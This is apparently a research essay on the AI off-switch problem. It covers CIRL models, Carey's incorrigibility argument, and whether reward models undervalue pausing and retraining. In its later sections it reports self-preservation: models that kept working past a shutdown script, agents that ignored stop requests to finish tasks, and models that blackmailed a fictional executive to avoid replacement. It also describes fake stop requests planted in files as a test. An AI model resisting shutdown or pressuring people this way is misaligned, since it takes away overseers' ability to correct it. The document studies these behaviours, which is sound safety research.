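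A normal distribution is a poor description of rare dangers. The value of a run of the machine has a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 500. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would make Δ about 197, when the true figure is about 1. It would imply that many runs are worth hundreds of units, although no run is worth more than one. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumption by working out the value of waiting for any belief and any pattern of errors:

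value of waiting = Pr(good)·Pr(allows | good)·(average gain) − Pr(bad)·Pr(allows | bad)·(average loss)

The last row of the table applies this formula to the inattentive overseer, counting her silence as permission. She allows about 90% of faulty runs because she isn't watching. The agent with the true loss expects to lose 3.5 units a run by relying on her, so it switches itself off. The agent that underestimates the loss waits for her, but it expects waiting to be only about 0.01 units better than acting, so a slight inconvenience would change its choice. Underestimating the loss therefore makes poor supervision look adequate to an agent that would otherwise insist on better supervision or stop.

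How an agent represents its uncertainty also matters. If the agent that has learned a loss of 1,000 stored only its average estimate for a run, 0.90, it would have no record that some runs are disastrous, and waiting would gain it nothing. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that an agent with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a human who makes mistakes. If communicating reduces its utility, it doesn't defer to a human who never makes mistakes either. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which an agent learned from 30 noisy preferences. An agent that kept only its single most plausible estimate never deferred, while agents that tracked their uncertainty, even roughly, sometimes did. They conclude that developers should not rely on models that give only a single prediction,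 as ordinary neural networks do.

Benavoli and colleagues identify another way for an agent to underrate an overseer. An overseer may have no settled preference between two options because each is better in a different respect, such as output or safety. If she has to choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An agent that assumes she ranks all options on a single scale will treat this inconsistency as error, lower its estimate of her β, and give less weight to her decisions about when to stop it.

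Developers cannot solve these problems by making an agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to defer but made it worse at choosing which action to propose, especially when it had many options. The machine's agent needs a belief that gives a severe fault its proper weight, and more doubt about everything else would not supply that.

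### Mistakes the agent does not know about

The Off-Switch Game belongs to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a family of models in which an agent tries to satisfy a human's preferences while learning what they are. The agent in the game may be uncertain, but its model of the situation is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer makes a mistake.

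In Carey's example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 unit and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. In one case in 10, a sign error in the agent's reward function turns the −50 into 54. The agent then believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so nothing the human tells it about her preferences can make it choose the safe one. In 5% of all cases, the agent has this error and the risky action is really worth −50, which contributes −2.5 units to the average outcome. Since no outcome is worth more than 2 units, the average is negative whatever the human does.

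Letting the human tell the agent to shut down does not help if the agent can decide whether to obey. An agent with the sign error sees shutting down as giving up a gain, so it ignores her. If the programmers force it to shut down on command, she can recommend the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys, which yields an average of 0.9 units. But this fails if the agent can avoid the situation in which the command works. Rewarding the agent for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Making it indifferent between shutting down and continuing is fragile, because even the slightest benefit from bypassing the button changes its choice.

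Underestimating the loss from a fault can have the same effect as a sign error. Suppose the machine's agent can overrule a press, and the overseer presses in 99% of runs with a fault and, by mistake, in 1% of runs without one. Because faults are so rare, about 99 presses in 100 are false alarms. With a learned loss of 1,000, the agent would still stop, because it would expect to lose about 9 units on average by carrying on after a press. With a learned loss of 100 or less, it would carry on and actually lose nearly 490 units on average. When faults are rarer, a press is more likely to be a mistake, so the agent's obedience depends more on knowing how bad a fault would be.

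A defender of the uncertainty approach can reply that Carey's agent is overconfident, since it gives no probability to its reward function being faulty. An agent that allowed for a fault would treat an unexpected shutdown instruction as a sign of one. Carey answers that the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that nobody can do the necessary calculations over all possible worlds and values. Designers will have to use approximations, which may also contain mistakes.

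Testing the agent's model before trusting it may not reveal the mistake either. Carey discusses a proposal by Smitha Milli and colleagues in which the agent follows the human's instructions for a trial period, then acts on its own model only if that model predicted the instructions accurately. He objects that an agent that cannot tell two actions apart could pass this test. The test also would not distinguish a model that puts the loss from a rare fault at 1,000 from one that puts it at 50,000. A trial of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of containing no fault, and then both models correctly predict that the overseer will do nothing. If there is a fault, both correctly predict that she will press the button.

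Carey's examples show that a mistake can remove the incentive to obey, but not how likely such mistakes are. These mistakes are most worrying in beliefs that ordinary experience does not correct, such as beliefs about the size of a rare loss. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that can override the agent even when much of the rest of its design is wrong. The agent would also need a small incentive to keep the module in place. He thinks such a system could probably be described within the CIRL framework, so his objection is to relying on uncertainty alone.

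### When the agent sees something the overseer cannot

The original game also assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent may do better by sometimes not asking, even when the human is perfectly rational, the agent shares the human's goals, and the delay does no harm.

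In the main example, an assistant has code that would delete files on a person's computer. The person knows whether her computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

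If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2, for an average of 1 over all four cases. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but now also gains 3 from legacy code on version 1.0. They lose 1 from legacy code on version 2.0 under both plans. Under the second plan, however, the person has no chance to stop legacy code.

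Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is an optimal policy if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and that never asking is optimal if the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a person who sees only the first digit of the version number does best with an assistant that always asks. If she sees the whole number, the assistant does best to run one type of code without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send messages can also make it ask less often, even though the messages help the human understand the situation.

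Although these plans give the human the highest possible payoff, Garber and colleagues object that the payoff may leave out some of what she cares about, in which case an assistant that bypasses her to increase it could make her worse off. Underestimating the loss from a rare fault would have the same effect. Garber and colleagues don't know how often examples like theirs arise in practice, and they assume a single round, free feedback and a rational human.

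The agent's inference should also take into account what the overseer can see. If the agent's sensors detect a crack that she cannot see, her silence in not pressing the stop button does not mean she approves of running a cracked machine. An agent that includes the crack in its description of the run, and treats her silence as approval of everything in that description, will wrongly infer that she does not mind cracks. This error becomes more likely as agents acquire information that people lack.

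### When the agent has nothing left to learn

An agent has an incentive to defer to its overseer because she knows something it does not. Each answer she gives narrows that gap, so an agent that had learned all it could from her would have no reason to defer. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. The agent might even prefer to learn about her preferences in some other way and then act without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their results assume that the button is the agent's only source of information, and they note that an agent with other sources may have an incentive to disable its off switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself whether to act.

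Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this argument, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute made against the approach of Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The article's example is an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. Such an AI could learn from people which colour they prefer, but not that they don't want the universe filled with paperclips. Similarly, the machine's agent might be unsure how much the overseer values output but nearly certain that faults do little harm.

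The overseer has reason to keep the button because she cannot easily tell whether the machine's agent has correctly learned what people want. An agent that has learned this seems to do no harm by not deferring. If it knew the true loss and could detect every fault, it would stop the machine itself, and the button would add nothing. The danger seems to come from an agent that has stopped learning and is wrong, which is a case of the mistaken models that Carey describes.

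Another reply is that a seldom-pressed button might preserve an agent's reason to defer by leaving it uncertain about the size of a loss. If the data do not identify that size, a Bayesian agent will remain uncertain however long it watches. But Δ depends on the average loss the agent expects, and uncertainty alone may not make that average large. An agent that thinks a fault is equally likely to cause a loss of 5, 500 or 50,000 units expects an average loss of 16,835, which gives a Δ of about 1. An agent that is unsure whether the loss is 500 or 1,500 has a Δ of only 0.1. Watching more fault-free runs will change neither agent's estimate of the loss.

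The argument is also weaker when the agent is uncertain about the facts rather than the overseer's preferences. Even an agent that knows exactly how bad a fault would be has to find out whether there is one in the current run. As long as the overseer can see faults and the agent cannot, the agent has a new reason to wait in each run. Better sensors would remove this reason. Garber and colleagues' result implies that an agent able to observe everything relevant that the overseer observes need never ask her. Her ability to stop the agent would then depend on something other than its need for information.

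Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no gain from the agent's task, however large, could justify disobeying it. They use what economists call lexicographic preferences. The agent would compare options first by whether they obey the instruction and only then by how well they accomplish the task, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before considering the second. The priority depends on what the overseer has said, and she prefers whichever she has told the agent to do, shut down or continue.

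Such an agent would obey mistaken presses too. With the overseer whose β is 2, this would waste about 0.12 units a run, compared with the 5 units the stop saves by preventing faults. The priority would not depend on the agent's estimate of the loss, so a long record without faults could not weaken it. But Benavoli and colleagues warn that such a priority would be hard to learn from preference data, which suggests that designers would have to build it in.

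## Whether reward models trained on ordinary conversations discount pausing and retraining

If an absolute priority for shutdown instructions would be hard to learn from preference data, as Benavoli and colleagues warn, a milder preference for keeping people able to pause or retrain an AI system may be hard to learn too. The argument that reward models discount pausing and retraining has five premises:

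1. People who compare ordinary answers seldom choose between one that keeps a pause available and one that does not.
2. Users almost never get to choose whether a developer can retrain the system.
3. A reward model that has little data on a feature gives it a low score.
4. An AI system trained against the reward model takes on that score.
5. Nothing else in its training corrects the error.

No published study appears to have tested how reward models score pausing or retraining, so we have to judge the argument from evidence about each of its steps and from experiments on how finished systems respond to shutdown.

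### What people get to choose

Nobody seems to have counted how many comparisons in a preference dataset concern pausing an AI system. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used two public collections, of about 77,000 and 850,000 comparisons. If one comparison in 10,000 concerned pausing, which is only a guess, the smaller collection would contain about 8 and the larger about 85. In the simple model used earlier, where the true weight was 5 and the prior mean was 0, those counts would give estimates of about 1.5 and 3.1.

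People often pause agents that run commands and edit files. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives figures from Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. This suggests that they had replaced permission prompts with interruptions, a form of control that took less of their time. An observer who saw only that they were turning off the prompts might conclude instead that they cared less about control.

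Most of these interruptions are presumably responses to ordinary mistakes, such as an edit to the wrong file. A reward model trained on them could learn which edits people dislike, but not how valuable a pause is when an agent is about to destroy a company's records.

Approvals are even less informative. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggested that their review can become habitual. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. According to Hyrax, a blog reporting Anthropic's test results second-hand, human reviewers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while an automatic classifier stopped 937. The reviewers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

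If those figures are right, reviewers approve about 86% of dangerous commands, and users approve 97% of commands overall. An approval is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely for an ordinary command as for a dangerous one. An agent that assumed users had considered each approval would conclude that nearly every request for permission had wasted their time, when many had stopped reading the requests. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they use their control when they have something substantial to read. Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual review when it published these results, so outsiders would need to repeat the tests before relying on the exact numbers.

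Retraining leaves almost no record of this kind. A user who switches back to an older version of a chatbot shows which version she prefers, but not whether she wants the developer to be able to correct either of them. The developer decides whether that is possible. But developers also pay people to compare answers and could ask them about retraining, so the evidence is scarce because of the questions developers have chosen to ask.

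### What a reward model assumes before it sees data

The earlier examples of shrinkage set the prior at zero, but developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, including much about emergency stops and kill switches.

Christian and colleagues show how much of this starting point survives. They had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Compared with reward models built on Google's Gemma, those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same preference data. The Llama-based one gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based one to variations of "Love".

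The researchers then trained their own reward models from the two starting points with identical data and settings. On the collection of 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Across their experiments, reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed a lot, although that group's method deliberately preserves more of the original language model.

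One-word answers about love and freedom differ greatly from decisions about shutdown. Still, if 100,000 comparisons are needed to shift a general leaning, eight comparisons about pausing would probably leave its score close to where it started in the underlying language model. That score could be high or low, because language models are trained on safety manuals and also on many stories in which machines fight to stay switched on. Two reward models with different starting points could score pausing differently for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. Thin data would then make the score arbitrary rather than consistently low.

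A better argument for a discount supposes that people usually prefer an answer that finishes the job to one that stops halfway to check with them. A reward model trained on ordinary comparisons then learns the drawback of a pause, which is unfinished work, from thousands of examples and its benefit from almost none. If the drawback is 1 unit and the true benefit is 5, the correct net score is 4. A reward model that has learned the drawback accurately but estimates the benefit at 0.4 gives the pause a net score of −0.6. The analyst who modelled a machine's output but had no term for the losses its stop prevented made the same error, and collecting more ordinary comparisons would not fix it.

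Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, hypothesises that reward models process rare cases with specialised groups of neurons, which receive little training and therefore make overconfident and inconsistent predictions. In Liu's theoretical bound, part of the error on rare cases shrinks with the square root of the number of rare examples, so halving that part takes four times as many examples. Liu reports no measurements. Even if the hypothesis is correct, inconsistent predictions would be too high in some cases and too low in others.

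Liu also describes an existing technique called pessimistic reward modelling, which gives conservative scores to unfamiliar cases because reward models often overrate them. This could discount pausing by design, since a plan with an unusual provision for pausing would lose points for being unusual. But a plan that resisted a pause in an unusual way would also lose points, so the net effect on a trained system is hard to predict.

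### From the score to the trained system

Developers usually train a chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model while penalising it for straying from the language model it started as. Christian and colleagues give a formula for the probabilities that result. For two possible responses, a and b, it implies:

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp(λ·(r(a) − r(b)))

Here π₀ is a response's probability before this training and π its probability afterwards. r is the reward model's score, and λ is how strongly training follows the scores. (The paper calls this β, which in the noisy choice model stands for a person's reliability.)

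If the reward model gives the same score to a response that keeps a pause available and one that does not, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. A language model that already tended to allow pausing would therefore keep that tendency under a score of zero, but the learned penalty weakens it. Suppose the language model starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the response that allows the pause, and λ is 2. With a net score of −0.6, the probability of allowing the pause falls from 80% to about 55%. With the correct net score of 4, it would rise to nearly 100%.

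Real training only approximates the ideal training this formula describes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also warns against equating a reward model's scores with the values of the language model it helps train.

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested language models with written questions and found early evidence that training against a reward model can affect attitudes to shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises their results as showing that models with more of this training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. A reward model that discounted shutdown would produce this pattern, but so would one that favoured answers in the voice of a committed assistant, which might say it wanted to go on helping. The test recorded what the models said about themselves, and those models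 are now several generations old.

Much of an agent's training no longer depends on human comparisons. In reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, an automatic check rewards the system for a correct final result. An agent that stops halfway gets no reward, whatever its reason for stopping. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports Palisade Research's suggestion that resistance to shutdown may come partly from this kind of training. If so, a system could resist a pause even if the reward model trained on people's preferences valued pausing correctly.

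A reward model could also misvalue shutdown even if it had plenty of data about it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a person whose final goal is for the agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are useful to her, so a careless learning method might treat each step as rewarding in itself. The agent would then have a reason to stay on indefinitely and keep collecting rewards for those steps.

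Developers can counteract such errors by adding training examples about shutdown. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested the effect of such examples in the unwanted direction, training models on single exchanges that argued against shutdown by pointing to lost context and unfinished work. An auditor model then raised shutdown, replacement or deactivation in 36 longer scenarios, and a judge scored the responses for self-preserving reasoning or actions. The trained attitude appeared in these conversations too, most strongly when the examples had been rewritten in one particular way. The experiment lacked a clean comparison with models that had learned no such arguments, and it did not test examples that accept shutdown. Still, the result makes it hard to maintain that a reward model's learned score for pausing will go uncorrected, since some explicit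 examples or written rules could outweigh it.

### Models that interfered with a shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the best-known experiment on finished systems, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems, which each model requested one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

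Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction told them to comply even if they could not finish the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. When it gave shutdown priority over any other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, studied a similar set-up at Google DeepMind, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter test, which counted the model as compliant only if its next move was the request that would shut it down.

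| Situation | Immediate compliance by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task is finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in the last three situations, in 500 runs each. When Gemini failed to comply despite an advance instruction to allow shutdown, its written reasoning included speculation in 89% of runs that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models were unsure which of two instructions took priority. They accepted that the models might have a mild preference for self-preservation, but thought this environment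 was too sensitive to wording to measure it.

A commenter on their article objected that staying on is useful for almost any task, so a model that disables a script to finish a quiz is already following the reasoning that worries safety researchers. An explicit instruction might override that reasoning without removing it, and nobody can write an instruction for every case. One of the two researchers replied that a goal set by the user is much easier to limit than one the model carries from one situation to the next. Another commenter cited an Anthropic experiment in which most models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement would have shared their aims. Anthropic could not determine how much of this came from a desire to survive, from faulty reasoning about the company's interests or from suspicion of the set-up.

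Even with clearer instructions, these experiments would provide limited evidence for the argument about reward models, because a choice between finishing a task and stopping reveals only the difference in value between the two. A model that overvalues finishing its task will make the same choice as one that undervalues being stopped. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to keep the task fixed and change the purpose of the shutdown.

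Thorstad gives four reasons for caution about Schlatter and colleagues' results. The task involved no significant harm, the results came from one task in one study, most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from Grok 4, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda's wording eliminated the resistance in the models they tested. He is arguing against the claim that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, and he is right that a mathematics quiz is weak support for it.

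His first reason also limits what the results can show about a discount. Shutting down a model in the middle of a quiz prevents no loss, so even a model that valued pauses correctly would assign little value to this one. The experiment measures obedience when a pause has no evident purpose, so it cannot show whether a model gives proper weight to a pause that would prevent a disaster.

### Stop requests during real work

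In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues published a much larger test, *ShutdownMod*. They took recordings of coding agents partway through a task, inserted a request to stop and asked a model to respond. They used half a dozen kinds of request, ranging from a plain order to stop to a message that the team had cancelled the task. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature to confirm the request came from its trusted operator.

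The researchers ran 63,000 tests, giving seven models six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings. Fifty recordings came from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to repair), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (developers' real conversations with coding agents). The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

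The researchers also ran 4,200 tests in which the request was plain text, with no signature or trusted operator. Finally, they hid 32 fake stop requests per model in files and query results that the agent read while working. The correct response to these was to carry on.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | SWE-bench, no signature | Terminal-Bench, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
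|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 11.0% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 6.7% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

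The percentages in the table are rates of non-compliance. With signatures, the agents complied or at least did no further work in about 98% of tests. Learning to follow instructions in general may be enough to teach an agent to obey "stop", even if few comparisons in its training concerned stopping. The large differences between models suggest that developers' choices matter too. Grok 4.6 almost always complied, although its predecessor Grok 4 had been the least compliant model in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment. The two tests are too different to show how much xAI's training had changed.

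An agent may ignore a stop request because it doubts who sent it. Fable 5 failed to comply in 23% of Terminal-Bench tests without signatures and in none with them. If it consistently undervalued being stopped, it should have failed to comply in some tests of both kinds. The version with signatures also told agents how to register a decision to stop, which may account for part of the improvement. On the same tasks, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses in the main tests called the request suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, which rarely checked the signature. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones.

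Other agents said the task came first. They gave this reason in 12% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, 22% on Terminal-Bench and 25.8% on SWE-chat. Some responses treated the request as a deadline. When Kimi was told to stop because it had nearly used up its text budget, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed the signature, so doubt about the sender cannot easily explain them. In all three settings, agents resisted least when the request cancelled the task, perhaps because they then had nothing to finish.

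A disobeyed stop request therefore does not show that an agent puts little value on people's ability to stop it. The agent may doubt the sender's authority or care a great deal about finishing. The stated reasons are also imperfect evidence of what caused the behaviour. Another model classified them from the agents' written responses, and 52.1% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason.

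The production-incident request came closest to giving the agent a serious reason to stop, because a company's live systems were reportedly down. The non-compliance rate for this request on Terminal-Bench was 6.1%, among the highest there, and the agents that ignored it usually questioned whether it was genuine. Raising the stakes in a request can make it look more like a trick, so any test of high-stakes pauses will have to account for this effect.

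External judges found the SWE-chat tests much harder to recognise as evaluations than the other two sets, so these results may better reflect ordinary use. But each test ended soon after the agent's response, and the researchers blocked any commands it proposed. Biyani and colleagues also note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would score as fully compliant. In the terms used for the factory machine, they measured how agents respond when someone exercises the option to stop them, but not whether agents help people to hold that option. If asked to speed up a process, an agent that always obeys "stop" might still remove the step at which a person could have said it.

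### What models prefer when asked

Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure language models' attitudes to being changed. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, and used the choices to estimate each model's utility for each outcome. They then added outcomes in which the model's preferences would later be reversed. Suppose a model strongly prefers A to B and slightly prefers C to D. If it rates a future in which it prefers B to A much lower than one in which it prefers D to C, it is more opposed to larger changes in its values. They used this pattern to score corrigibility, and found that larger models scored lower.

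This is the nearest thing to evidence about retraining, but the question leaves out that developers retrain a model because something is wrong with it. It asks whether the model would like to start preferring a bad outcome to a good one, which is a change for the worse by the model's own standards, and it mentions no fault that the change would correct. Refusing such a change is compatible with valuing retraining highly, just as an overseer can value the stop button highly and still leave it alone during a sound run. Mazeika and colleagues caution that the scores do not show that present models actively resist having their values changed.

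Stated preferences of this sort may also be unstable. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (*Beyond Mimicry*, 2025) had eight models play a game in which they could choose 1, 2 or 3 points. In five versions, choosing 3 points also brought a consequence such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, at an intensity from 0 to 10. In a sixth, choosing 2 points brought free time instead. A model with a consistent aversion to shutdown should take the 3 points when the intensity is low and give them up beyond some threshold. Of the 48 combinations of model and version, 26 showed no detectable trade-off and only 5 showed a meaningfully coherent one. A single measurement of how much a model minds being shut down may therefore depend as much on the wording of the question as on the model.

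### A direct test of the discount

All these experiments examined finished AI systems, whose behaviour reflects the original language model, the reward model, training on tasks and the instructions they were given. Researchers could remove most of the other influences by having the reward model alone score pairs of responses that are identical except that one keeps a pause or retraining available.

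In one pair, an agent might propose two plans for moving a company's customer records to a new system. Both plans do the same work, but one leaves the old system running for a week so that an operator can halt the move. Another pair might offer two ways of updating an AI model, one of which keeps the records and earlier version that developers would need to retrain it. Reward models may give higher scores to longer or more careful-sounding answers, so each pair needs a control in which the extra sentence is just as long and careful-sounding but describes no safeguard.

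Reward models learn only differences between scores, so a raw score has no natural zero and would be hard to interpret. The researchers could instead express the value of protection as a length of delay. If keeping the old system available adds 0.6 to a plan's score and each hour of delay subtracts 0.2, the protection offsets up to 3 hours of delay. If people who knew the odds would accept 30 hours, the reward model undervalues the protection by a factor of ten.

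The descriptions should also vary the chance of a failure and the loss it would cause. They should include a version with no danger, as Mikaelson and colleagues did with their intensity of 0. When the chance of a loss is small and the loss is measured in hours of work, a loss ten times as large should justify roughly ten times the delay.

The researchers would test whether rarity causes a discount by training several reward models on the same 77,000 ordinary comparisons, plus 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons about protection. They should repeat this with at least two starting language models, because Christian and colleagues found that the starting model affects the resulting reward model. Before training, they could compare the probabilities each language model assigns to the two plans to see roughly which one it already favored.

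| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Accepted delays are too short from every starting point and lengthen as comparisons about protection are added | Rarity causes a discount |
| Accepted delays are too short from some starting points and too long from others | The value is unknown and the score is inherited |
| Accepted delays match people's with no added comparisons | There is no discount to correct |
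| Accepted delays barely change when the possible loss grows | The reward model knows that the danger is bad but not how bad |

A further stage would train an agent against each reward model and give it tasks where nobody mentions stopping but the agent could save time by removing a person's chance to intervene. If the discount carries over to the agents, those trained against the reward models with the shortest accepted delays should remove that chance most often.

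The reward models that Christian and colleagues trained have only two or three billion parameters, and the code and data are public, so a university laboratory could probably afford the experiment. Its results might not hold for the much larger reward models that leading developers keep private. Those developers could score the matched pairs with their own reward models without training anything new.

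## Other evidence about the value of protection

Researchers need to know how much people value a safeguard before they can judge whether a reward model undervalues it. Ordinary conversations contain little evidence of this, but people produce other evidence when they maintain their buildings, halt their own projects or answer surveys. A developer who trusts none of this evidence can set the value by rule instead.

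### Traces of past precaution

Suppose a robot starts work in an office and finds a fire extinguisher that nobody has ever used, but its gauge reads full and its tag has ten yearly inspection stamps. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) presents an algorithm that learns people's preferences from traces like these. In the paper's main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been moving around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so the robot infers that she took care not to break it.

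The algorithm works backwards from the present state, s₀. For each candidate set of reward weights θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the paths that could have led Alice there:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(path | θ)

It then picks the weights that make the present state most likely. Jeon and colleagues explain that this also fits their noisy choice model, if we treat the present state as people's choice from all the states they could have brought about.

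The owner of the extinguisher decides each year whether to pay for an inspection. Let v be what a year of protection is worth to her, minus the cost of the inspection. With β set to 1, she pays with probability σ(v), so the probability of ten inspection stamps in a row is σ(v)^10. This is about 2 in a million if the inspection costs 1 unit more than the protection is worth, 62% if the protection is worth 3 units more than the inspection costs, and nearly 100% if it is worth 10 units more. The stamps therefore show that she values the protection at roughly the price of an inspection or more, but not how much more. They are evidence of this even if there has never been a fire, because each stamp records a decision to keep the protection. If a fire code requires the inspections, however, she may be paying only to avoid a fine.

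In one of Shah and colleagues' simulated rooms, a toy train needs this kind of upkeep and stops after ten steps unless someone gives it a fresh battery. The room had two batteries earlier and has one now, and the train is still running. The algorithm infers that Alice wants the train to run, and the robot delivers the last battery even when its instructions mention only the purple door. But the algorithm also infers that Alice dislikes batteries, because the evidence fits both explanations about equally well. Similarly, the office robot could conclude from the stamps that the owner enjoys inspections.

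The algorithm fails when people never had an opportunity to cause the harm. In another room, the vase was nowhere near Alice's route, so the algorithm gave broken vases almost no weight and the robot walked through the vase on its own route. When the robot was not given Alice's starting position, the algorithm included routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase, and the robot left it alone. Similarly, an extinguisher in an unused corner is weak evidence that people value it, since nobody had a reason to move it, while one that has blocked a convenient shelf for ten years is much stronger evidence.

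The robot must also assume how long people have been at work. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to avoid, but it underestimates how much people value what they actively pursue. Someone who picked two apples in 100 steps does not seem to care much about apples. Similarly, if the robot assumed that ten inspections were spread over a century, it would infer that people had neglected inspection.

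Shah and colleagues used small gridworlds, told the robot how the world works and listed the relevant features by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced much of this hand-supplied information with learned models, and its algorithm reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state. Neither study tested safeguards. Some protection also leaves no trace of anyone's effort. Shah and colleagues give the example of atmospheric oxygen, which people need but did not put there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it.

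### When a developer stops its own work

AI developers sometimes give up time or revenue to halt a system. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for deployment, and had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Reuters reported the same month that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its permissions (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

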